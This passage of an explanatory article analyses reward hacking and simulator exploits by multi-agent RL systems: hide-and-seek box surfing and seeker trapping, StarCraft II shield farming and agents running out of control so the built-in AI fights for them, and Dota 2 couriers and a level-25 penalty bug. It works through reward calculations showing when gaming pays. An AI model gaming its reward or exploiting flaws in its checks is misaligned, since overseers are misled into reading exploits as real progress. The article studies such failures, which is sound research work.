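The hiders eventually learned to lock every box during the preparation phase, before building their shelter. A seeker can climb a locked box but can't ride it. The defense was incomplete, and the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned it. Baker and colleagues think teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

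The researchers kept box surfing in the game and presented it as the fifth stage in their main result. Baker told Quanta Magazine that it was unexpected but "exciting" when it happened. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, quoted by The Sociable, that the agents end up using tools "to break our simulated physics". Yet in the paper's closing discussion, the researchers list surfing and running away as examples of agents exploiting small inaccuracies in the environment, and call for ways to generate environments without such "unwanted behaviors".

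It was practical to treat the exploits differently because players could counter only some of them. When a hider runs away forever behind a box, the seekers can't respond, so neither side learns much from the rest of the match. The same is true when a ramp has gone through a wall. Hiders could counter surfing by locking the boxes, which the rules already allowed. Competition could therefore limit surfing without a software change, although this took about 78 million more matches.

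One exploit could also have prevented another. Seekers need a ramp to get onto a box, so if hiders had routinely pushed both ramps off the field, seekers could not have started surfing, and the last two stages would probably not have appeared. Keeping the ramps in play preserved the game as the designers intended it, but also made box surfing possible.

### Trapping the seekers before the game starts

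The hiders also surprised Baker and colleagues in a variant where the seekers collect food and the hiders try to protect it. The simulator scatters 50 pellets over the middle of the field, and the three hiders have seven elongated boxes and 100 steps to prepare. The hiders pushed the two motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes, rather than building a large fort around the food as the researchers had hoped.

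The preparation phase stops seekers from acting but doesn't fix their bodies in place, so hiders can move them. Like rocket jumping, this trick combines rules that each work as written, and it needs no faulty physics. The designers had not considered that a hider might move a seeker like any other object.

This variant already included a penalty of 1 point for hiders that went too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase, to keep them near the food. Baker and colleagues tried different versions of it:

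| Penalty near the wall | Training steps before the trap appeared | What the hiders did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35 billion | Trapped the seekers, with one hider staying inside the trap |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | Trapped the seekers and got out |
| Throughout the match | 140 billion | Stayed near the center and pushed the seekers away with a long box |

Each extension of the penalty doubled the training time, but the hiders still found a way to push the seekers into a corner. The penalty was based on the hiders' positions, so it didn't stop them from gaining an advantage by moving the seekers. Fixing the seekers in place during the preparation phase would have addressed the cause more directly.

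### Later versions of the game

Other researchers have since trained agents in hide-and-seek or rebuilt it, but their published results don't settle which exploits depend on MuJoCo. *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for spreading training over thousands of processors, used OpenAI's environment and lists four stages, ending with hiders locking the ramps. Agents in *AutoDIME* also reached ramp defense in the quadrant environment, the last stage that Baker and colleagues saw there. *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) added drone-like flying agents, but its stated questions concern the design of rewards and training, not exploits.

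The most relevant version for comparing engines comes from *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (2023). Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues rebuilt the game in Madrona, a system that runs thousands of matches at once on a graphics processor. Their version simulates 1.9 million steps per second, about 270 times as many as OpenAI's original code on a 32-thread processor. From this speed, they estimate that a single graphics card could complete all the stages in about a day and a half, but they didn't report strategies from a complete training run.

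Madrona's hide-and-seek replaces MuJoCo with its own physics library, which uses a method called XPBD to separate overlapping bodies, mainly by correcting their positions. Ramp removal could therefore become easier, harder or impossible, depending on how XPBD handles a ramp pressed into a corner. Box surfing should be less affected. If agents can still apply force to themselves while standing on a box they have grabbed, they should be able to ride it under any reasonable physics engine. A full training run in Madrona would be a good test of this.

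*AgentGarten* (2026) uses a different version of hide-and-seek, played by pretrained AI models with prior knowledge of objects and tools. The agents act by writing short Python programs. A neural network generates the images they see, while ordinary code determines what happens in the game. After each round of five matches, the agents record lessons for the next. Hiders were building shelters by the fourth round, and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by the tenth.

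The *AgentGarten* experiment reports none of OpenAI's four exploits, but they had less opportunity to appear. The hider finishes preparing before the seeker starts, so it can't keep running from the seeker while carrying a box. The seekers had also played only about fifty matches by the time they used ramps, whereas OpenAI's agents needed 380 million to discover box surfing.

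## StarCraft II battles: farming shields and handing control to the built-in AI

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 22 small battles that test how well a team of agents can learn to fight together. It runs on *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players normally gather resources, put up buildings and command armies. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) kept only the fighting and gave every soldier on the learning side its own agent. *HLSMAC* (2025), which introduces a newer StarCraft test, lists SMAC among the most popular benchmarks for cooperating agents.

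Two of SMAC's creators, Mikayel Samvelyan and Jakob Foerster, later described two exploits their agents had found. In one, the agents let damaged enemies recover in order to damage them again. In the other, the agents walked out of the area where the training program controlled them, and StarCraft's own AI fought in their place. The two accounts, in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, are each about a paragraph long and give no figures, but other researchers have examined SMAC's reward and code closely enough to show when the first exploit increases the agents' reward.

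### The battles and their reward

An agent in SMAC sees only what is within nine map squares of its soldier, and can attack enemies within six. At each step it moves in one of four directions, attacks a chosen enemy or stops. Medics heal teammates instead of attacking. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the agents.

Samvelyan and colleagues measure success by the share of battles won. For training they offer two rewards, which all the agents on a team share. The sparse reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing in between. The default, a shaped reward, also gives points during the battle. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, a lightweight copy of SMAC that doesn't need StarCraft, describe its standard version:

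points per step = health and shield removed from enemies + 10 for each enemy killed + 200 for winning

SMAC then scales the points:

reward = 20 × points / (all enemy health and shields + 10 for each enemy + 200)

A team that destroys every enemy once therefore scores 20, whatever the size of the battle. Scaling multiplies every reward in a given battle by the same number, so it doesn't change which policy is best for that battle.

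The standard version has no penalty for losing soldiers. Michalski and colleagues saw a possible effect of this in a battle where three long-range Stalkers face five Zealots, which must get close to attack. The Stalkers learned to alternate between retreating and shooting, but became careless when few Zealots were left.

### Letting the enemy recover

Zealots and Stalkers belong to the Protoss, one of the three races in StarCraft. All Protoss units have a shield that attackers must deplete before they can reduce the unit's health. If a unit takes no damage for a while, its shield regenerates, but its health doesn't.

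The shaped reward gave agents points for damaging shields as well as health. Samvelyan recalls that the agents repeatedly passed up chances to eliminate Protoss units, let the units' shields recover, and attacked them again. The shields were a renewable source of points, like the reappearing targets in CoastRunners.

The reward from one cycle can be calculated for one of SMAC's simplest battles, two Marines against one Zealot. By StarCraft's standard values, the Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Its shield starts to return after ten seconds without damage and grows by two points a second. A SMAC step lasts half a second of game time, so a full recovery takes 20 steps of waiting and 50 of growth. D4MARL's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*, a guide to the benchmark, gives the time limit for this battle as 150 steps. The designers intended a maximum reward of 150 + 10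 + 200 = 360 points.

The table compares three plans, assuming that the Marines remove five points per step whenever they shoot, can stay out of reach while they wait, and earn points for shield damage no matter how often the shield has regrown. Its last column applies a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the value Samvelyan and colleagues used.

| Plan | Steps | Points | Scaled score | Scaled score with discounting |
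| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kill the Zealot at once | 30 | 360 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Remove the shield, let it regrow once, then kill | 110 | 410 | 22.8 | 9.8 |
| Farm the shield until time runs out | 150 | 132 | 7.3 | 4.3 |

One round of farming followed by a win earns the most total points. A second full round would leave too little time for the kill, so the team would miss the 200-point bonus. With discounting, a quick win without farming is clearly best. A round of farming adds 50 points but delays the much larger reward for winning by 80 steps, and a point that arrives 80 steps later is worth only about 0.45 of a point now.

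A general condition follows from this. Suppose the team has just removed the shield. Let V be the discounted points it can expect if it now goes for the kill, and R the discounted points for removing a full shield. If regrowth takes w steps and removing the shield takes s, another round pays when

γ<sup>w</sup>R + γ<sup>w+s</sup>V > V

For the Marines, R is about 48, w is 70 and s is 10, so farming is worthwhile only if V is below about 43. A guaranteed kill is worth about 264. If a failed attempt earns nothing and removing the shield is safe, the Marines should farm only when their chance of a kill is less than about one in six. Without discounting (γ = 1), another round of farming is always worthwhile if it leaves time for the kill.

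With these reward values, farming mainly suits a team that can't yet win, as most teams can't early in training. The published results fit this. Samvelyan and colleagues report that two Marines trained with QMIX, the best of the three methods they tested, won every test battle against a Zealot in a typical run. The Marines took turns shooting so that the Zealot kept changing its target. Samvelyan doesn't specify the reward in use when agents farmed shields, so those agents may have trained with a smaller bonus for winning, or none.

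Points for damage can also hold a team back when shield regrowth isn't involved. In a battle called corridor, six Zealots controlled by agents face 24 Zerglings, which are small, fast attackers. To win, the Zealots should first move to a narrow passage where the Zerglings can't surround them. Moving there earns no points in itself, and the agents in the 2019 tests stayed where they were and collected points for damage. In a typical run, they won no test battles.

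### How the reward counts regrowth

The calculation above applies only if the agents lose no points when a shield regrows. Another way to measure damage is to subtract the enemies' current health and shields from their previous total. When a shield regrows, the result is negative, and the agents lose the points they will gain by removing it again. Over a whole battle, the gains and losses add up to the enemies' starting total minus their final total, so farming adds nothing.

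Michalski and colleagues believe that agents in SMAC lose points when an enemy heals, which they call "potentially unintended" because the agents have done nothing wrong. But *UneVEn* (2020), which presents a training method and tests it on SMAC, says that SMAC's original reward function also takes the absolute value of the result, making negative numbers positive. Agents could then earn points simply because an enemy's shield was growing.

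The two descriptions give the same reward as long as damage exceeds recovery. If a team removes 30 points in a step while other enemies recover 10, both give 20. If the team removes nothing, the first gives −10 and the second gives +10. Waiting for a shield to regrow is exactly the second situation, so the difference matters a great deal for farming. In the Marine battle, one round of farming followed by a win totals:

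- 360 points if regrowth counts against the agents;
- 410 points if regrowth counts for nothing;
- 460 points if regrowth counts in their favor.

Using the absolute value would raise the highest chance of making the kill at which farming is still worthwhile from about 16 percent to 38 percent. The discount on future rewards would still favor a quick win for a team that can reliably get one.

### Handing the battle to the built-in AI

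Foerster recalls that the second exploit appeared in the first experiments without reward shaping, when the agents earned nothing for damage. The reward rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to defeat the other team. They then found that the agents had instead learned to run out of what Foerster calls the simulator's "field of control". Outside it, StarCraft's built-in AI took over their soldiers, and it was "pretty competent".

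The reward did not reveal the problem because it depended only on who won. With the sparse reward of the published benchmark, a team that loses every battle averages −1. If the agents learn to leave the area at the start of each battle, and the built-in AI then wins half of the battles between equal armies for them, the average reward rises from −1 to 0 and the win rate from zero to 50 percent. On a graph, either change would look like steady progress in fighting. Shield farming is easier to spot because the score can rise above 20, or rise while the win rate stays flat.

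Fighting well requires several soldiers to choose targets, keep their distance and retreat at the right moments. Running in one direction is much simpler to learn, and it earned the same reward because the built-in AI did the fighting.

The flaw was in the wrapper, which stopped carrying out the agents' chosen actions when soldiers were outside a certain area but still rewarded the agents for the result. The rest of the simulator could have been working correctly. StarCraft's built-in AI is a normal part of the game, and the designers wanted to reward winning.

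It is less clear how sophisticated this AI was. Michalski and colleagues concluded that it gives the enemy soldiers no orders in SMAC. Instead, a script in each map file makes them march toward a point, usually where the agents start, and attack anyone they meet. SMAC's designers set the opponent to the "very difficult" level, and the 2019 paper describes the setting as having a significant effect on how enemy soldiers fight. But when Michalski and colleagues ran agents that chose actions at random in three battles, with the same random numbers each time, the rewards were identical at every difficulty level, to at least the tenth decimal place. They stayed the same even when the researchers removed the AI player from the game.

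The AI that took over Foerster's agents may have been equally simple, with soldiers automatically picking targets and shooting at them. It could still have fought better than the agents could early in training.

### The fixes and the order of events

According to Dharna and colleagues, Samvelyan and colleagues fixed the handover by changing the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. They could instead have subtracted points whenever the AI took over, but changing the boundary was more direct. A penalty would have had to outweigh the reward for winning with the AI's help, and the agents would still have lost control of their soldiers during a takeover.

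Ordinary StarCraft soldiers return fire automatically when attacked. For the published benchmark, Samvelyan and colleagues also replaced the learning side's soldiers with copies that don't, so that the agents would have to discover tactics themselves. WhiRL's *SMAC*, the instructions that the benchmark's research group publishes with the code, says new battles should use such soldiers too. With ordinary soldiers, an agent could choose to stop and leave some of the fighting to its soldier's automatic responses. Neither source links this measure to the handover, so it may have been a separate precaution.

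The fix for shield farming is less well documented. Dharna and colleagues write that the exploit was patched but don't explain how, and Samvelyan's own account describes only the behavior. Subtracting regrowth from the reward would work, as would rewarding damage to each point of shield only once. If *UneVEn* describes the released code correctly, the patch didn't completely remove the incentive to farm shields.

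It is also uncertain which exploit came first. Dharna and colleagues say that the agents farmed shields first and broke the simulator after the researchers had patched that exploit. Foerster's phrase "the first experiments" suggests the opposite order, since agents that earn nothing for damage have no reason to farm shields. But Foerster may have meant the first experiments of that kind, which could have followed earlier ones with shaping. The researchers may also have stopped the farming by rewarding only wins, in which case both accounts would be correct. Foerster's version is somewhat stronger evidence, though not conclusive, because it describes personal experience, while the other order comes from a linking sentence outside Samvelyan's quoted account.

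Now that many researchers use SMAC, its rules make some bugs easier to fix than others. To keep results comparable, the 2019 paper forbids changes to the map files or game mechanics used for evaluation, but it allows researchers to adjust the reward through the settings provided. A reward fix doesn't spoil comparisons, because results are measured by the share of battles won. A boundary fix affects the battle itself, so it must be made before people start comparing results.

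### Farming in a copy of the benchmark

Four years after SMAC appeared, a form of farming returned in SMAClite. Michalski and colleagues wanted to correct what they saw as an unfair penalty for enemy healing, so they made the reward count only the health that enemies lose to attacks. As a result, enemy healing did not reduce the agents' reward.

The exploit appeared in a battle called MMM2, in which ten soldiers face twelve and each side has one Medivac, a flying medic. The agents left the enemy Medivac alive until last, and even stopped shooting at damaged enemies so that it could heal them, although the best plan in ordinary play might be to shoot it early. They scored an average of 24.63. Under StarCraft's standard health values, each point of scaled score in this battle equals about 60 points of damage. If the team won every time, the extra 4.63 points above 20 came from about 280 points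 of healed damage, more than the full health of two Marauders, the toughest infantry on the enemy side.

Farming works better here than in the Marine battle because the agents spend less time waiting. A Medivac can start healing at once, without the ten-second delay of a Protoss shield, and the agents can shoot one enemy while the Medivac heals another. The Medivac can't heal itself, so the agents can still kill it at the end and collect the bonus for winning.

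Michalski and colleagues then tested the same agents in the original SMAC without further training. The agents' average score in MMM2 fell to 6.70. Scores also fell sharply in most other battles, including ones where the agents hadn't farmed, because SMAClite moves soldiers and times their attacks differently. The loss of farming was therefore not the main reason for the drop in MMM2.

The handover can't recur in SMAClite in its original form, because SMAClite has no StarCraft AI to take control. Shield farming could more easily return. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the equation for SMAC's reward describes the damage term only as the reduction in each enemy's health, with no mention of regrowth, plus the usual 10 for each kill and 200 for a win. A researcher who rebuilt the reward from that description could easily make farming rewarding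 again.

### Predictable opponents

Later versions of the benchmark address a different weakness, that SMAC's battles are too predictable. SMACv2, a 2023 revision, varies the battles at random. *HLSMAC* describes the purpose as making agents respond to what they observe, which they need to do less when each battle starts the same way.

The enemy's behavior is predictable too. In *SMAC-Hard*, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that agents exploit weaknesses in the single script that controls it. Enemy soldiers attack the nearest agents in sight and keep changing targets, so a team can learn to manipulate them. SMAC-Hard lets researchers write other scripts, choose among them at random or train the enemy team. It also tests agents against scripts they never met in training, and Deng and colleagues report that skills often transfer poorly. *SLICR* (2026) uses SMAC-Hard with a mix of scripted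 and trained opponents.

Whether manipulating the enemy's targeting is an exploit depends on the battle. Samvelyan and colleagues designed some of the original battles around it, including the one in which two Marines take turns distracting a Zealot, so in those battles it is an intended tactic. Deng and colleagues make a good case that winning this way is weak evidence of how the same team would do against an enemy that chooses its targets differently.

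## Dota 2: a simplified rule that shaped how the agents played

OpenAI's agents for the online battle game *Dota 2* beat the world champions in April 2019. Eight months earlier, they had stood out mainly for attacking almost without pause. OpenAI traced this habit to a simplified rule for delivering items, which it had written and published. In the hide-and-seek and StarCraft cases, by contrast, the developers learned about the flaws by watching their agents.

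The Dota agents also trained for a time with an error that heavily penalized them for reaching a high level in the game, but they still beat good amateur players.

### OpenAI Five and its restricted game

In *Dota 2*, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Towers guard the paths to each base. Heroes collect gold and spend it on items, some of which restore health. An even match lasts about 45 minutes.

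*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that were copies of one neural network. Each agent controlled one hero and chose about 20,000 actions per match. The agents started with random weights and learned by self-play. They earned 5 points for winning and smaller rewards for things like gold, experience and damage to enemy buildings.

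At first the agents played a much reduced game. In June 2018, both teams had to use the same five heroes, and neither could fight Roshan, a powerful monster that drops valuable items. OpenAI (2018) described most of the restrictions as parts of the game it hadn't integrated yet, and it lifted them over the following months. Scripts chose which items to buy and controlled the courier, a flying unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes.

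### Why five couriers made constant attack pay

A normal Dota team in 2018 shared one courier, and enemies could kill it. OpenAI's rules for a public benchmark match on August 5, 2018 instead provided five invulnerable couriers, one for each hero. This made a new routine possible:

1. A hero attacks, loses health and uses a healing item.
2. A script buys a replacement.
3. The hero's own courier flies the item to the front. It doesn't have to serve a teammate first, and the enemy can't stop it.
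4. The hero heals on the spot and keeps attacking.

In the normal game, a badly hurt hero usually has to leave the fight to recover. When an attacker leaves, the attacking team is one fighter short until that hero returns, and the defenders also get time to heal.

The reward weights that Berner and colleagues published help explain why agents would learn this routine. If x is a hero's share of full health, its health is worth

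x + 1 − (1 − x)<sup>4</sup>

points, and the agent gains or loses the difference whenever x changes. A hero that falls from full health to 20 percent loses about 1.2 points. An item that then restores 40 percent of full health earns back about 0.8. Destroying one of the outermost towers earns 2.25 points for every hero on the team, most of it while the tower is still losing health. (These figures leave out OpenAI's adjustments for match time and for the other team's rewards.) A hero that walks home also gets its health points back, but it earns nothing from the tower in the meantime.

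The agents benefited from the healing because it gave them extra time at the front. Taking damage subtracts as many points as healing it adds, so they couldn't farm their own health the way the StarCraft agents farmed enemy shields.

Both teams had the extra couriers, but only the agents had trained entirely with them. The human team had five players from the top 0.05 percent, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reported that the agents won the first two games in about 22 and 25 minutes and lost the third after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for them.

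In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, the player MoonMeander recalls being about to kill an agent's hero when a courier arrived with a healing salve, which the agent used instantly. "No way a human could have done that," he said. A script flew the courier, so the agent was responsible only for using the salve. One of MoonMeander's teammates killed the hero soon afterward.

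OpenAI later acknowledged that many viewers felt they were not watching "Real Dota". Part of the skill in the ordinary game is deciding when to retreat, who gets the next delivery and how to keep the courier alive. The five couriers made the timing of retreats much less pressing and removed the other two decisions.

### Other reasons for the aggression

OpenAI seems to have thought about how people might abuse an invulnerable courier. The benchmark rules allowed "no exploiting them by scouting or tanking", meaning players couldn't use couriers to spy on the enemy or absorb attacks. This ban mainly concerned the human players, since the agents didn't control their couriers. The rules didn't limit deliveries. OpenAI never said whether it had expected the nonstop attacks, but it later wrote that the extra couriers "led Five to develop" this style of play, which suggests that it hadn't planned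 for it.

OpenAI's explanation accounts well for how the agents could keep attacking, but less fully for why they attacked so early, because the reward also encouraged early attacks. Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of match time, so that the richer late game wouldn't dominate training. As a side effect, a tower worth 2.25 points at the start is worth 1.35 after ten minutes and 0.81 after twenty.

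At one stage, the agents also preferred to move as a group of five along a single path and fight any opponents who came. Berner and colleagues attribute this to higher short-term reward, though it meant giving up resources elsewhere on the map. Some of the aggression continued after the simplified rule ended. Even the final agents, which had trained with one courier for months, relied heavily on group battles and were more willing than people to attack at low health.

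### Back to one courier

On August 18, OpenAI switched to a single courier that enemies could kill, four days before the agents' first match at The International, Dota's annual world championship. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the company expected the change to weaken the agents for a while, but feedback from the Dota community had convinced it that the games would be more exciting. OpenAI carried the trained agents over to the new rule, using a method it calls surgery, and continued training them.

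A delivery could now help only one hero at a time, and the items could be lost on the way, according to The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018). In the published reward, every hero on the team loses 2 points when a courier dies, twice what a hero loses for its own death.

The agents lost both of their matches at the championship. Berner and colleagues' list of major matches puts these losses in context:

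| Date | Opponent | Couriers per team | Agents' result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 5, 2018 | Benchmark team | Five | Won 2, lost 1 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | Five | Won 1, lost 2 |
| August 22, 2018 | paiN Gaming | One | Lost |
| August 23, 2018 | Chinese professionals | One | Lost |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | One | Won 3 |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | One | Won 4 |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | One | Won 3 |
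| April 13, 2019 | OG, the world champions | One | Won 2 |

Observers disagreed about how much the agents' style had changed. Mike Cook, whose commentary the writer gwern relayed in notes on the first match, thought the agents had become less aggressive and noticed them going after Roshan twice. Before the second match, OpenAI reduced the smaller rewards to make the agents concentrate on winning. The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018) found them more aggressive than the day before. The courier rule was the same on both days, so if that impression was right, the new rewards or the different opponent must have caused the change.

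### Whether the change cost them the matches

OpenAI didn't believe that the courier change caused the losses. Greg Brockman, its co-founder and chief technology officer, was more open to that possibility in The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*. Asked what had been different this time, he named the strength of the professionals and the removal of restrictions, including the one that had let heroes heal without abandoning an attack. He also said that OpenAI had estimated its chances of winning at 30 to 40 percent beforehand.

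The best evidence for OpenAI's view is that the agents lost a series 2–1 to Team Secret, one of the world's top teams, while they still had five couriers. They were therefore already struggling against the best players. Brockman also mentioned losses to several non-professional teams in the week before the championship, but the courier rule changed that same week, and he didn't say which rule those games used.

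Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the courier's effect. OpenAI moved to a new version of Dota on August 17, and the next day it removed some information it described as "cheating" observations. In the last days before the championship, the team hurriedly changed the size of each training adjustment. A third party chose the heroes at the championship, whereas the agents had picked their own in the two benchmark games they won.

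OpenAI published no measurement of how much the switch weakened the agents. Berner and colleagues chart the agents' skill over time, but they tested every version on the final form of the game, so the chart doesn't isolate the old rule's effect. The agents also estimated their chance of winning as they played, but gwern quotes Brockman as saying that this output had become unreliable, probably because OpenAI had stopped training it. A proper test would have been to train two copies of the August agents for the same length of time, one under each rule, and then play both against the same opponents with one courier.

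The agents' later wins all came with one courier, so any handicap from the simplified rule did not last. OpenAI (2019) attributes those wins to eight times as much training computation, and reports that the agents that beat OG won 99.9 percent of games against the version from The International. That figure somewhat overstates the newer agents' advantage, because the games used a version of Dota that the older agents hadn't trained on. It also can't show what the older agents still had to learn after four days of retraining in August.

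### The penalty for reaching level 25

Heroes gain experience during a match and rise through levels, up to a maximum of 25 at the time. In June 2018, OpenAI disclosed that a bug had given the agents a large negative reward for reaching level 25. The version that had beaten amateur teams contained this bug and others.

Those agents were already strong. They had won all their games against a team of employees from Valve, the company that makes Dota. They had won two of their first three games against an amateur team around the 93rd percentile of players, and two of three against a semi-professional team around the 99th.

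The penalty probably did little damage because it applied so late. The agents' four recorded matches on June 6 lasted between 15 and 32 minutes, and few heroes reach level 25 in that time. Discounting also reduced the penalty's effect on earlier decisions. At the start of that training run, a future reward lost half its value for every 46 seconds of delay, so a penalty ten minutes away counted for about one eight-thousandth of its size. OpenAI gradually lengthened the half-life to five minutes, which raised that fraction to a quarter.

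By then the agents had some reason to avoid level 25, and the simplest way to do so was to win before reaching it. Subtracting the other team's rewards, as OpenAI did, wouldn't have removed this incentive, because a hero still lost points on reaching that level. OpenAI doesn't describe how the agents responded. If the penalty pushed them toward quick wins, the effect would have been hard to notice, because quick wins also look like good play.

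A mistaken bonus of the same size could have been much worse, because training would have steered agents toward it. Agents able to collect it would have had a reason to prolong matches and gather experience instead of finishing the game, much like the boat that circled in CoastRunners. Training steers agents away from a mistaken penalty, and they can still learn to play well if they can avoid it without giving up anything important.

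Early in training, the agents were too weak to fight Roshan, so they sensibly learned to stay away. Berner and colleagues found that the agents still avoided Roshan after they had become strong enough to win. The researchers randomized Roshan's health during training so that weak agents would sometimes meet a weak Roshan and learn that the fight could be worthwhile. Even an accurate penalty can hold agents back if it discourages a skill they need, whereas the false penalty at level 25 affected something they could mostly do without.

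In a LessWrong comment in *Jsevillamol's Shortform*, Jsevillamol (2021) offered the bug as evidence against the common idea that small errors in a goal grow into large ones under training. Jsevillamol called the case "hardly conclusive" and suggested distorting rewards on purpose to find out when behavior breaks down. That caution is right because OpenAI compared the buggy code only with a version in which it had fixed several bugs together, including rare crashes, so the comparison can't establish how much the penalty alone reduced performance.

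### A chosen rule and an accidental error

The courier rule was the easier of the two flaws to fix because OpenAI had included it in its published list of restrictions. When viewers complained about the style of play, OpenAI could readily identify the cause and reverse it. The level 25 penalty wasn't on any list, and the agents were winning, so OpenAI had little reason to look for it.

The penalty was the only bug. The couriers worked as OpenAI had programmed them, and the agents played well by the rules they had. Their constant attacking therefore isn't an exploit in the strict sense, although it is close to rocket jumping in Quake. It still departs from the intended task, because OpenAI wanted to master the ordinary game, in which heroes have to stop and heal.

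An earlier OpenAI agent, which played one against one in 2017, found an unplanned advantage while training under standard tournament rules. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how the agent learned to cast spells from where its opponent couldn't see it. This kept the opponent from gaining charges for a magic wand, an item that restores health. OpenAI learned about this game mechanic from a professional player, Sumail. The trick was just as useful to human players, since they played under the same rules.

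## What changes when several agents learn at once

The Quake, hide-and-seek, StarCraft and Dota agents all learned alongside teammates, and in three of the four games their opponents were learning too. The table compares seven strategies from these games, including the Dota attacks, even though the rule behind those attacks was deliberate.

| Strategy | Where the flaw is | Who gains | Needs a partner? | Can an opponent answer it? | Who ended it |
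| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quake III: shooting a teammate forward | Probably the rules for hits, which push teammates without hurting them | The runner, and the shooter if the team scores | Yes | Partly, by tagging the runner or copying the trick | Nobody, as far as DeepMind reported |
| Hide-and-seek: running away behind a box | Rules: the field had no edge | Hiders | No | No | OpenAI, with walls and a penalty |
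| Hide-and-seek: pushing ramps out of the field | Engine: contact between ramp and wall | Hiders | No | No | OpenAI, with a penalty in at least one version |
| Hide-and-seek: box surfing | Movement action, which also works off the ground | Seekers | No | Yes, by locking the boxes | The hiders, incompletely |
| StarCraft II: farming shields | Reward | The whole team | Yes, teammates must hold their fire | No, the enemy follows a script | The benchmark's developers |
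| StarCraft II: handing over to the built-in AI | Wrapper | The whole team | Probably not | No, the enemy follows a script | The benchmark's developers |
| Dota 2: attacking without pause | A delivery rule that OpenAI chose | Either team | No | Yes, by doing the same | OpenAI, after feedback from players and viewers |

Only box surfing met its match in an opponent that learned. Developers had to end most of the others.

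### A teammate as a tool

An agent alone in a game can exploit only what the software does to its own character, but an agent with a teammate can also exploit what the software does to another character. In Quake, for example, the shooter can push the runner, but it needs a reason to spend time doing so.

In an invented example, a flag carrier is running home, and a teammate can either shoot the carrier in the back or go after an opponent. The push from the shot raises the chance of a capture by 10 percentage points, but the shooter gives up a 30 percent chance of a tag by stopping to aim. A tag is worth 1 point and a capture is worth 6 to the carrier, as in Quake's scoring. The table shows how one shot changes each player's expected reward.

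| Reward scheme | Shooter | Runner | Does the shooter learn the habit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual: players earn points only for their own captures and tags | −0.3 | +0.6 | No |
| Quake's points: a teammate's capture also earns 5 | +0.2 | +0.6 | Yes |
| Team: the two players split all individual points evenly | +0.15 | +0.15 | Yes |

In general, the shot pays for the shooter when

p × W > c

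where p is the added chance of a capture, W is what the shooter earns from a teammate's capture, and c is what the shooter gives up. Here W must be more than 3.

The Quake agents did have a reward of this kind, because Jaderberg and colleagues rewarded an agent when its teammate captured a flag. Their list of events also includes a teammate picking up or returning a flag, but these earn nothing by default. Quake's scoring is therefore close to a team reward for captures and individual for most other events.

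The main agents used their own weights for these events, with starting sizes between 0.1 and 10. In the example, such an agent would learn to shoot its teammate only if it weighted a teammate's capture more than three times as heavily as a tag. If the researchers drew each event's weight separately, some agents probably met this condition from the start. If they drew one number per agent, all events began with equal weight, and agents could meet the condition only after later changes moved the weights apart.

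OpenAI Five had a setting called "team spirit" that controlled the mix of individual and team reward. OpenAI raised it during training from 0, where each hero received only its own reward, to 1, where each received the team's average. If the same setting is applied to the individual scheme in the example, the shot becomes worth taking once team spirit passes two thirds. An exploit that needs a partner could therefore appear late in training just because the developers had changed this setting.

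Shield farming in StarCraft requires a different kind of cooperation, in which every agent on the team must refrain from killing the enemy, since a kill ends the farming. The agents all receive the same reward, so none of them gains individually by making the kill.

### Opponents that make exploits worth learning

When an opponent improves, ordinary play wins less often, which can make an exploit the better strategy. Suppose seekers win 60 percent of their matches with ramps and would win 50 percent by surfing on boxes, so they have no reason to surf. If the hiders then learn to lock the ramps away, and ramp use wins only 20 percent, surfing becomes the better choice even though it works no better than before. This is consistent with hide-and-seek, where surfing appeared only after the hiders had learned to defend against ramps.

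The hiders still had to lock the boxes in every match, because the flaw remained and an unlocked box would have made surfing effective again. An exploit can therefore keep affecting play after agents have mostly stopped using it.

Baker and colleagues note that a team can discover a new skill without a matching change in its reward, so they also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. When seekers learned to surf on boxes, box movement rose only slightly during the main part of the match. The hiders' defense was easier to see because they locked more boxes during preparation.

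### Why a shared exploit can go unnoticed

In a symmetrical game such as capture the flag, an exploit available to both teams may not affect the win rate at all. Suppose two equal teams each average 10 captures per match, and an exploit adds 3 to the average of any team that uses it:

| Who uses the exploit | Average captures | Win rate of the first team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither team | 10–10 | 50 percent |
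| Only the first team | 13–10 | Above 50 percent |
| Both teams | 13–13 | 50 percent |

If a developer checks only who wins, the first and last rows look the same. In self-play, both teams usually run the same policy, so training can go from the first row to the last without spending long in the middle. The total number of captures rises, but a developer could easily mistake this for better play.

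Matchmaking can hide an exploit even when only some agents use it. Jaderberg and colleagues mostly matched each agent against players it had about an even chance of beating. An agent that improved through an exploit would soon have met stronger opponents, and its win rate would have moved back toward 50 percent. Its skill rating would still have risen, but developers hope to see ratings rise, so the increase might not have made them suspicious.

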